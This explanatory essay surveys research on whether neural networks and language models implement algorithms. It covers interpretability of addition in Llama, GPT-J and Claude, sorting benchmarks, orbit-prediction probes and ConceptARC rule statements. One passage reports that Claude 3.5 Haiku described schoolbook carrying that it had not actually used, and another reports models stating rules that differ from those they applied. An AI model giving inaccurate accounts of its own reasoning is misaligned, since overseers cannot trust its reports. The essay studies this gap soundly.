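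How much this matters depends on how the algorithms are related. The network trained on two pairs was a good match for both the full algorithm and the one that compares only the first pair as a separate step. These are compatible because the second is a description of the first that leaves out a step.

*Causal Abstraction* applies the same idea to bubble sort. The full description has a variable for every comparison and for every number the method carries along the list. Without these variables, the description contains only the list after each sweep. If we then combine all the versions of the list and keep only the last, the description contains only the sorted list, and we can no longer distinguish bubble sort from any other sorting method. Each simpler description is a correct abstraction of the one before.

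Two algorithms may store different intermediate values without either being a coarser version of the other. If both match the network equally well under equally simple mappings, we cannot tell from swaps alone which one the network implements.

### Judging a network by what it learns next

Swaps cannot show which of two algorithms a network implements in a simple case that the philosopher John Morrison (2024) discusses in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*. A network learns to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and then add two ($2x+2$), or add one and then double ($2(x+1)$). The intermediate value is $2x$ in the first algorithm and $x+1$ in the second. Either value determines the input, so copying either one from a run on 4 into a run on 1 changes the output to 10. Any set of neurons that holds one value also holds the other in a different code.

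Morrison proposes to look at how quickly the network learns related tasks. If it uses $2x+2$, then learning $4x+2$ requires one change, from doubling to multiplying by four. Learning $4x+4$ requires two, because the number it adds must change as well. If it uses $2(x+1)$, the situation is reversed. It can get to $4(x+1)$, which equals $4x+4$, in one change, but to get $4x+2$ it needs $4(x+\tfrac12)$, which takes two. A network that has memorised the four answers must change all four in either case:

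| Current method | Changes to learn $4x+2$ (6, 10, 14, 18) | Changes to learn $4x+4$ (8, 12, 16, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| $2x+2$ | 1 | 2 |
| $2(x+1)$ | 2 | 1 |
| Memorised answers | 4 | 4 |

According to Morrison, these differences in learning speed make it true that a network implements an algorithm, and are not merely evidence of a hidden part that makes it true. On this view, a network can implement $2(x+1)$ even if nobody can find a part of it that represents $x+1$.

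Morrison trained two small networks, identical except for their starting values, on the original task, and then retrained them on six others. The first was faster to retrain on $4x+4$, $8x+8$ and $12x+12$, and the second on $4x+2$, $8x+2$ and $12x+2$. He concludes that the first does not implement $2x+2$ but might implement $2(x+1)$, and that the second does not implement $2(x+1)$ but might implement $2x+2$.

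The evidence is better for the first network than for the second. A network that gives the original answers starts with an average squared error of 30 on $4x+2$ and 54 on $4x+4$, so it may learn $4x+2$ faster because it has less to correct. This difference in starting error cannot explain why the first network learned $4x+4$ faster. The comparison also covers only two networks, and learning speed can depend on many details of training.

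As Morrison acknowledges, the account has the surprising consequence that which algorithm a network implements depends on its learning rule and training data. If we copied a network's parameters into a second system that ran it the same way but learned by a different rule, the two would do the same arithmetic and give the same answers. They could still count as implementing different algorithms, because they would learn new tasks at different speeds. Morrison argues that this is less objectionable than it seems. It would be a strange result for someone who wants to know how a network produced the 5 in a sorted list, since that has already happened and cannot depend on later training. But learning speed is directly relevant for someone who wants to know what a network will learn easily. Geiger, Harding and Icard also want explanations to predict what a system will do after further learning,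 but they do not make this part of the definition of implementation.

### The case against algorithms in networks

Some philosophers and neuroscientists deny that we can understand neural networks in terms of algorithms. Morrison lists Patricia and Paul Churchland, William Ramsey, and Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording among them. They can accept that a network carries out a definite series of multiplications and additions, but they deny that it is really following a shorter and more familiar procedure, such as "compare the pairs, then compare the results".

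The best case for this view starts from the fact that an artificial network's parameters, and the rules for using them, already describe it completely and exactly. An algorithm would have to add something to that description, and in most networks nobody has found parts that correspond to its steps. As Morrison observed in 2024, the successes concerned a handful of circuits on a handful of tasks, and perhaps such parts are rare. Researchers usually choose tasks for which they already know an algorithm, which makes them more likely to find one. Even then, the match is often imperfect. For example, the extracted sorting programs gave different outputs from their networks on some lists. Sutter and colleagues also proved that the match can come from the mapping between the network and the algorithm. If we have to restrict that mapping to suit our interests, the algorithm may belong to our description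 and not to the network.

Training rewards right answers whether or not the process behind them has a short description, so the process a network learns may not have one. Lillicrap and Kording pointed out in 2019 that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of parameters. They proposed that we may understand such a network better through its design and training than through a summary of what it computes.

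This argument is serious for large networks trained on tasks with no known algorithm, but much weaker for the small networks in the earlier sections. Next-larger lookup predicts that a network will leave out repeated numbers. The exact list of parameters implies this too, but nobody would see it there without first working out the method. The explanation of why single-stage networks fail on crowded lists also predicted failures on short lists that no random test would have included. A description that is simple, holds up under interventions and predicts new mistakes meets the standard we apply to explanations elsewhere in science, even if it is approximate and depends on a chosen level of detail.

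Some trained networks therefore probably do implement a recognisable algorithm, but many may not. We can only tell whether a particular network does by examining it.

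## How language models add and sort numbers

General language models learn to add even though sums make up only a tiny part of the text they learn to predict. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, got 98 per cent right, while the older GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B got 80.5 and 77.2 per cent. Any of these 10,000 sums may have appeared in the training text, so researchers have had to look inside the models to find out whether they use a lookup table.

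### Two paths to one answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Single neurons in a large model are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million units called features, of which only about 235 are active on an average token. To see what a feature responds to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when the feature was active.

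Two groups of features compute the sum in parallel. One group represents rough sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other group represents last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough estimate only has to be within four of the true sum, because no two numbers in a range that narrow share a last digit.

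The feature for the endings 6 and 9 is like one entry in the table of single-digit sums in Levesque's Book B. The model cannot skip this step and detect the last digit of the sum directly. A unit adds up a contribution $p$ from the first number and a contribution $q$ from the second, and is active if the total is positive. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, because both make 5. We can rearrange the two totals:

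$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)].$$

The left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right is positive. The unit is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So the model needs units for particular combinations before a later unit can cover all the ways to make 5.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down and the rough-size path continued almost unchanged. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. That match may be a coincidence, because suppressing the features for the ending 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

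The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 in text that contains no written sum, which a table of memorised sums would not explain. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature helps the model predict that an observation starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes will end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

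The features belong to an imitation of the model, not to the model itself, so the evidence is indirect in that respect. The imitation has a normalised error of about 22 per cent, so it misses part of what the model's layers do.

### The model's own explanation

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95. It described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When they traced the answer 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before.

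The way the model learned to explain addition differs from the way it learned to add. People explain addition in terms of carrying, so a model that predicts human text learns to write that explanation. This training doesn't reward an explanation for matching the model's internal calculation.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a direct test of whether language models use a carried one when adding. The test swapped internal values between sums with and without a carry. The swaps at first seemed to locate the carry in the middle layers, but they had probably moved the tens digit of the answer instead, because it always changed along with the carry in those examples. With randomly chosen pairs of sums, in which the two do not change together, the test failed completely.

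A correct description of a method is therefore no evidence that the model used it. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models reported their internal states accurately, though inconsistently. It also notes that a report can be accurate without being based on the model's internal state, since a model can call itself a transformer only because training taught it to. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a report as introspection only if the internal process causes its content. By this standard, Claude's explanation would not have counted as introspection even if the model had carried the one, because it would probably have written the same explanation however it added the numbers.

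Training can improve self-reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a sceptical review, singles out an experiment in which researchers trained models to give certain attributes more weight than others when making choices. The models' reports of these weights correlated with the real weights at about 0.5, rising to about 0.75 after training on accurate reports. But the weights are lasting tendencies, whereas the steps for computing 36 + 59 occur only during that calculation. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), faithful reports emerged in training long after good performance, which also suggests that doing a task and reporting on it are separate skills.

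*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people have a similar problem. In one line of research, psychologists secretly switched some of the choices people had made, then asked them for their reasons. Their explanations for switched choices differed little in wording from those for real ones.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by studying neurons directly. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on problems such as 226 − 68. They located the circuit, the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic, by patching in values from other problems. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, it kept 96 per cent of the full model's performance.

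The 96 per cent figure is based on the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token, so a correct answer that comes a close second counts almost as much as one that comes first. The figure therefore does not mean that 96 per cent of the answers were right.

In the later half of Llama 3-8B's layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough for arithmetic. Many of them respond to a simple pattern. In 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, to a particular remainder or to two equal numbers. No single rule gives the answer, but a few together can narrow it down. Suppose a second neuron favoured results from 140 to 165 and a third favoured numbers ending in 8. Only 158 would satisfy all three rules. Nikankin and colleagues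 call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers classified 91 per cent of the important neurons as following at least one such rule. A neuron qualified if the inputs that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the inputs the rule covers, so its activity could depart from the rule fairly often. They had chosen the types of rule after looking at the neurons.

Ablations provide stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. Switching off neurons for several rules that apply to the same problem lowered accuracy more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that do not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

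The models' mistakes also look like failures of many weak rules. On problems that Llama 3-8B got wrong, the relevant neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer than on problems it got right. A shortage of rules was not the cause, since the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average.

Language models seem to use some of the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in different forms. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared problems written in symbols, as Python code and in words, and found a shared core of neurons in three Llama 3 models. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. But a probe can already read the answer in the layers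 these values come from, so the copying may simply have supplied the answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models encode answers the same way across forms than that they calculate them the same way.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how a model represents a single number. They found that nine quantities describe the vector for a number $a$ well: the number itself, and its position on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In symbols, these are

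$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

A circle stretched along a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so the whole arrangement is called a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced the vector for one of its numbers with the corresponding vector from another sum. At the best layer, the real vector raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34 on average, and a version rebuilt from the nine quantities raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the shape is not so flexible that it can fit any data.

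They propose that the model adds numbers by adding angles, as in the Clock method of small networks. On the circle of ten, each step is 36°, so 36 lies at 216° (six steps) and 59 at 324° (nine steps). These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, or five steps, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle of 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95. The circle of 100 would be enough if the angles were exact, but an error of 10° shifts its result by almost three numbers. The same error is less than a third of a step on the circle of ten.

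In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together at the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later feed-forward layers turn it into an answer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which attention moves information and feed-forward layers combine it, in models that are good at arithmetic but not in models that are bad at it.

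Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted waves to the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons, about 1 per cent of the total. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of its performance. They could not isolate the step that would make this the Clock method, which is combining two helices into one. They accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1-8B. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix recovered only 66 per cent of the effect of the real vector.

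### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues find no algorithm in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark find a trigonometric one in the same models. Much of this conflict comes from measuring different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the waves that enter a neuron, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the inputs for which it is active. A neuron that receives a wave with period 10 will be active for sums with certain last digits, and one that receives a wave with period 100 will be active for a range of sums. Both kinds of neuron would appear in Nikankin and colleagues' list of rules. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also consistent with this account, since the circle of ten could supply the last digit and the circle of 100 the rough size.

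A factual disagreement remains about whether waves are enough. Nikankin and colleagues regard them as part of a larger mechanism. Some of Claude's features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, which supports this view because these few waves do not capture that pattern.

The groups also disagree about what counts as an algorithm. Estimating the size of a sum, looking up its last digit and choosing the number that fits both is a definite procedure. If every step were accurate, it would give the right answer for all sums of two-digit numbers. In practice, the models carry it out with many imprecise rules, and it does not extend easily to longer numbers, because the estimate for a ten-digit sum would still have to be within four of the true value.

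### Longer numbers and newer models

Some models treat every digit as a separate token and write a sum from left to right, so they have to work out the carry into each digit before they write the digits to its right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers.

In the sum 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The remaining parts, 23, 92 and 36, add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1 and the answer begins with 6. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal values vary smoothly with this quantity, 1.51, rather than recording only the whole-number carry. When the quantity is close to a whole number, as 0.99 is, a small inaccuracy can change the carry, which explains why so many of the model's mistakes are digits that are off by one.

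Qwen3-4B therefore seems to have something like a carry, but it resembles Claude's estimate of size more than the schoolbook procedure, which starts with the rightmost digits. Probes could often read the correct digit from the model's internal values even when the model wrote a wrong one. Wen and colleagues also used probes to detect and correct mistakes as the model worked. Probe results are weaker evidence about the model's method than an intervention would be, because a probe can do some of the calculation itself.

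*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma4-12B by changing its internal values. It looked for 22 directions in those values where a swap between two problems would also swap the answers. The swaps produced the other problem's complete answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of problem. The 11 most wave-like directions recovered only 23 per cent of this effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama 3.1-8B. The helix may therefore describe some models much better than others.

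Gemma4-12B received problems as text and as images. Directions learned from one format recovered only 53 per cent of the effect in the other. A rotation and a change of scale raised this to 91 per cent, while a random rotation failed. The model appears to arrange numbers in the same pattern for both formats but along different directions.

Gemma4-12B also works out more than the first digit of an answer before it begins to write. For pairs of problems with answers such as 52 and 57, Juan and colleagues swapped only the directions that have no immediate effect on the choice of digit. The model still wrote the correct first digit, but in 78 per cent of these cases it then wrote the second digit of the other answer. They found the same pattern in Ministral-3-14B.

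Models can also use ordinary addition where another method looks more natural. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama uses base-ten addition to work out the month five months after October, as if adding 10 and 5 to get 15 and then converting that to March. The alternative is to move round a circle of 12, much as the small networks do in modular addition. Llama correctly answered 65 per cent of questions about months, 71 per cent of those about weekdays and hours, and 97 per cent of plain sums.

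### Missing and invented items in long lists

Evidence about how large language models sort comes mostly from their outputs. Herbold (2025), in *SortBench*, asked seven models to sort lists of 2 to 256 numbers or words and to return nothing but the sorted list. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the results describe an earlier generation:

| Model | Sorting | Faithfulness | Valid format | Total |
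|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.969 | 0.914 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.919 | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.842 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.819 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 0.795 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.915 | 0.716 | 0.843 | 0.704 |
| DeepSeek-r1 (70B) | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.638 | 0.524 |

The sorting score measures only whether the items in the output are in order, while the faithfulness score falls when items are missing or new ones are added. A model that turned 8, 3, 5 into 3, 8 would get full marks for sorting, 0.83 for faithfulness and 0.92 in total. A model can therefore get a high score even if many of its lists are wrong.

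All seven models dropped items from long lists and added items that were not in the input. Llama 3.1 did much worse on lists of 256 items than on shorter ones, and it often left out the minus signs of negative numbers. Some models' sorting scores rose on longer lists while their faithfulness fell sharply, because their output was in order but did not contain the same items as the input.

Repeated items were less of a problem. GPT-4o scored 0.998 on a set of diagnostic lists, half of which contained every item twice. A model that only looked up the next larger item at each step would omit half the items in those lists and score at most 0.94 on the whole set. But since every item in those lists was repeated, GPT-4o could have followed a simple rule such as writing everything twice.

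Number words, which the models had to sort alphabetically, caused a different kind of mistake. The correct order for "eight, three, five" was "eight, five, three", but the reasoning model o3-mini, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, often converted the words to numerals and returned 3, 5, 8. The models without such reasoning did not do this, though GPT-4o still sorted long lists of number words unreliably.

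DeepSeek-r1, the other reasoning model, often wrote far too much. It compared words letter by letter, copied the list repeatedly, or searched for an equation that would generate the numbers. Sometimes its final answer was an explanation of sorting instead of a sorted list.

### Sorting directly, in writing or with a program

A language model can sort a list by writing the sorted list without intermediate steps. It then has to work out each token of the answer in one pass through its layers. A correct answer shows that some internal process picks the right item each time, but not whether this process resembles looking up the next larger number in the list.

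Direct sorting gets less reliable as lists grow. *SEPO* (2026), a paper on improving prompts, reports that Llama-3.1-8B correctly sorted 79 per cent of lists of up to five words, but only 31 per cent of lists of 16 words or more. A model that places each word correctly 95.4 per cent of the time would sort 79 per cent of five-word lists and 31 per cent of 25-word lists. A small, constant error rate per word could therefore explain the decline without any change of method.

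If a model writes out intermediate steps, the text serves as its working memory. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained a small Llama model to multiply by writing down every digit, product and carry. A model that does not carry digits internally can do so in writing if it writes the carry before the answer and then uses it. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying only after it had given the answer.

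When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a correct answer is evidence of an algorithm only if it depends on the written steps. Herbold looked at summaries of o3-mini's reasoning for one long list per task. For about half of the tasks, the summary only restated the problem, yet the list was correct. The summaries may have left out steps, but they are not evidence that the model sorted these lists in writing. One could test whether the answer depends on the written steps by changing a written comparison and checking whether the final list changes.

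Later reasoning models made fewer mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no errors when it used extended reasoning to put items in chronological order, and GPT-5 made almost none when ordering US presidents. o3-mini had almost solved SortBench by early 2025, so lists as long as SortBench's are probably no longer hard for reasoning models to sort.

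A model's sorting steps are easier to check if it has to take them as explicit actions. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) describes a model that learned to sort four numbers by requesting comparisons and swaps, and was right every time after about 70 training steps. Another model trained on this task averaged 6.1 comparisons and 2.1 swaps. Four numbers form six pairs, so it made about as many comparisons as it takes to check every pair. Random lists of four need at least 1.9 swaps on average, so few of its swaps were unnecessary.

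A model can also write a program and run it. If it calls Python's built-in sorting function, Python supplies the sorting algorithm. Success shows that the model recognised the task, wrote a working command and copied the whole list into it. If the model writes a bubble sort program instead, it has also stated an algorithm precisely enough for a computer to run. A correct list doesn't show in either case that the model could have carried out the steps itself. Ben Slama and Armetta make the same point about multiplication, where calling an outside tool often gave 100% accuracy but did not teach the model the method.

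*BeyondBench* (2025) reports that access to code improved GPT-5's results on various algorithmic tasks by 15 to 55 per cent. Models can still fail by not using a tool when they should, giving it badly formed input or misreading its output. *Once Upon an Input* (2025) lets the model choose for each question whether to write a program or reason in text. A program suits sorting a list of words, but some test questions show the steps of a sort and ask which one is wrong, so the model has to follow those steps.

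Code and a language model can also share the work. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) found that Qwen3 models often failed to pick the largest of 100 or 1,000 numbers when asked directly. It proposes instead to run Python's ordinary procedure for finding a maximum and ask the model only which of two numbers is larger, so the algorithm is entirely in the code. In Cai and colleagues' bubble sort network, by contrast, the network chose the steps and ordinary code compared the numbers.

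## Right answers without the rule, and rules stated but not followed

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right answer to 36 + 59 but described a method it had not used. Getting an answer right and stating the rule behind it are separate abilities, and in 2025 several research groups measured the gap between them. Newer language models have since replaced the ones they tested, but *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far academic studies trail the latest AI models, notes that studying older models does not in itself make findings wrong. Later studies suggest that some of these gaps have closed and others have not.

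### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His model predicts where a planet will be, but it says nothing about forces. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The law also applies to many problems other than orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law as well.

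Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, to predict the planets' next positions. It did this well, even for solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues used a test they call an inductive bias probe to find out what else the network had learned. Many functions can fit a few examples of a new task, so the one a learner settles on reveals its tendencies. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's motion follows entirely from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that relied on Newtonian mechanics should therefore treat planets in similar states similarly, whatever the new task.

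Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples of a quantity that depended only on the state, and trained a copy of the network on each. They compared the copies' predictions with those of a simple model that received the state directly. The copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

In a more specific test, they trained the network to predict forces. When they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression is an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including

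$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

The formula on the left does not contain the distance. Its value always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the force always varies by less than a factor of two. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance divides the force by four. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used a simple method that received the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

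Their experiments with the board game Othello offer a clue to what such networks may learn instead. They trained networks of several designs on lists of moves, and more than 99 per cent of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. When they trained a network further to reproduce the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The original training had rewarded only predicting moves, and the network had recovered enough of the board to do that.

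### Objections to the orbit test

The strange formulas are better evidence that the force predictions were bad than of any particular rule inside the network. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no simple law, it will probably return an odd one that varies with the sample. Five different formulas therefore do not mean that the network holds five laws of gravity.

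The network could also predict the orbits in its training data without learning about forces. Each simulated planet responds only to the pull of its star, so its path is an exact ellipse and Kepler's model is enough to predict it. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but the network could not have inferred that mass from the positions because it has almost no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by revealing two force values from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion. They still recovered an incorrect formula, $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, so the difficulty of inferring mass is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

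*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. The vectors for these tokens start out random, so the network has to learn from examples which intervals are neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned this only roughly. When they reconstructed a circular orbit from the token vectors, it came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate position for the planet, the network cannot calculate the distance to the star, which it needs to calculate the force.

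They then trained new transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Linear probes measured how well the networks' internal values encoded the force and the dimensions of the ellipse, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Past positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
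| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The equation of motion suggests why. If $\vec r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$ and $\Delta t$ is a short time step, then

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + \vec a\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\vec a$ is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. A network that sees only two positions can get the first two terms by simple arithmetic, but it has to work out the acceleration. One that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue it. This gave better predictions far ahead, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise.

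A network can therefore predict orbits without Newton's law and still follow a correct rule, Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues were right that good predictions do not show that a network has learned about forces. Their result does not show that transformers cannot learn about forces, nor did they claim so. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the question was only "have they done it so far?" Liu and colleagues used probes, which show that the force is present in the network's values. The probes do not show that their two-position network would do well when retrained on new tasks, the kind of test Vafa and colleagues ran.

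Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the other forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models may have failed to recognise where the law applied.

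### Grid puzzles solved by another rule

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after the same change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues designed a simpler version called ConceptARC, with 480 tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". People got 91 per cent of the tasks right and OpenAI's GPT-4 got 25 per cent, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

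In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the tasks to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to write down the rule as well as the final grid. The researchers judged whether each rule was the one the designers intended, an unintended rule that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

In one task, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. The models received each colour as an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours, sort them by digit and return the second smallest. For example, this rule would correctly give 7 for the row 3, 7, 9, but it would also give 7 for the row 7, 3, 9, where the middle colour is 3.

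The table shows the results when the models could also run Python code. The third column is the share of correct grids in the text version for which the model stated an unintended or wrong rule. The last column is the share of all tasks, solved or not, for which the model stated the intended rule.

| Model | Correct grids (text) | Of these, unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids (images) | Intended rule stated (images) |
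|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw the tasks as pictures, got 73 per cent right on their first attempt. Only about 7 per cent of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, but for another 19 per cent the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. On these figures, people solved between 54 and 68 per cent of all tasks with the intended rule, depending on how one counts the unclassified cases, and o3 solved at most 55 per cent. The difference between people and o3 could therefore be large or close to zero.

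Other evidence suggests that the difference between people and models is real. People's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers. But this may partly reflect the format, because the models were reading digits. People might also look for numerical patterns if they had to solve the puzzles as tables of digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues accept the point but reply that others had used high scores on the same text format to argue that models reason with human-like abstractions.

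A few examples always fit many rules, so an unintended rule is not in itself a mistake. It matters because it gives different answers from the intended rule on new grids. Similarly, a network that sorts widely spaced numbers correctly but fails on closely spaced ones has a rule that matches sorting only on some inputs.

The study also depends on the rules the models wrote down, which may not be the ones they used. Beger and colleagues found that the grids followed the stated rules in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined. This makes the rules more credible, but a model could still reach a grid in some other way and then write a rule that fits it. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 tasks three times each, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases.

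When the models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Gemini stated the rule four times as often as it produced the grid. The models had trouble reading a grid's size from an image, and o3 did much better when it could run Python code to analyse the image. Accuracy on the image puzzles therefore underestimates how often the models found the rule, whereas accuracy on the text versions overestimates it.

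### New tasks for the same concepts

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have seen its tasks in training. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each concept. They tested only models with downloadable weights, which were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right on average.

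The model's scores varied widely between concepts. It got 83 per cent right on tasks about the centre of a grid, but only 40 per cent on tasks about order, 36 per cent on "same and different" and 33 per cent on counting. It scored low on order even though language models of this size can usually sort a short list of numbers. In these puzzles, the model first has to notice that the rule is about order and then work out which property of the objects to order by.

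Each task had ten test grids, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the tasks. Even so, the models probably had a reliable rule for some tasks but not others, because a model that got each grid right with a probability of 63.5 per cent, independently of the others, would get all ten right on only about 1 per cent of tasks.

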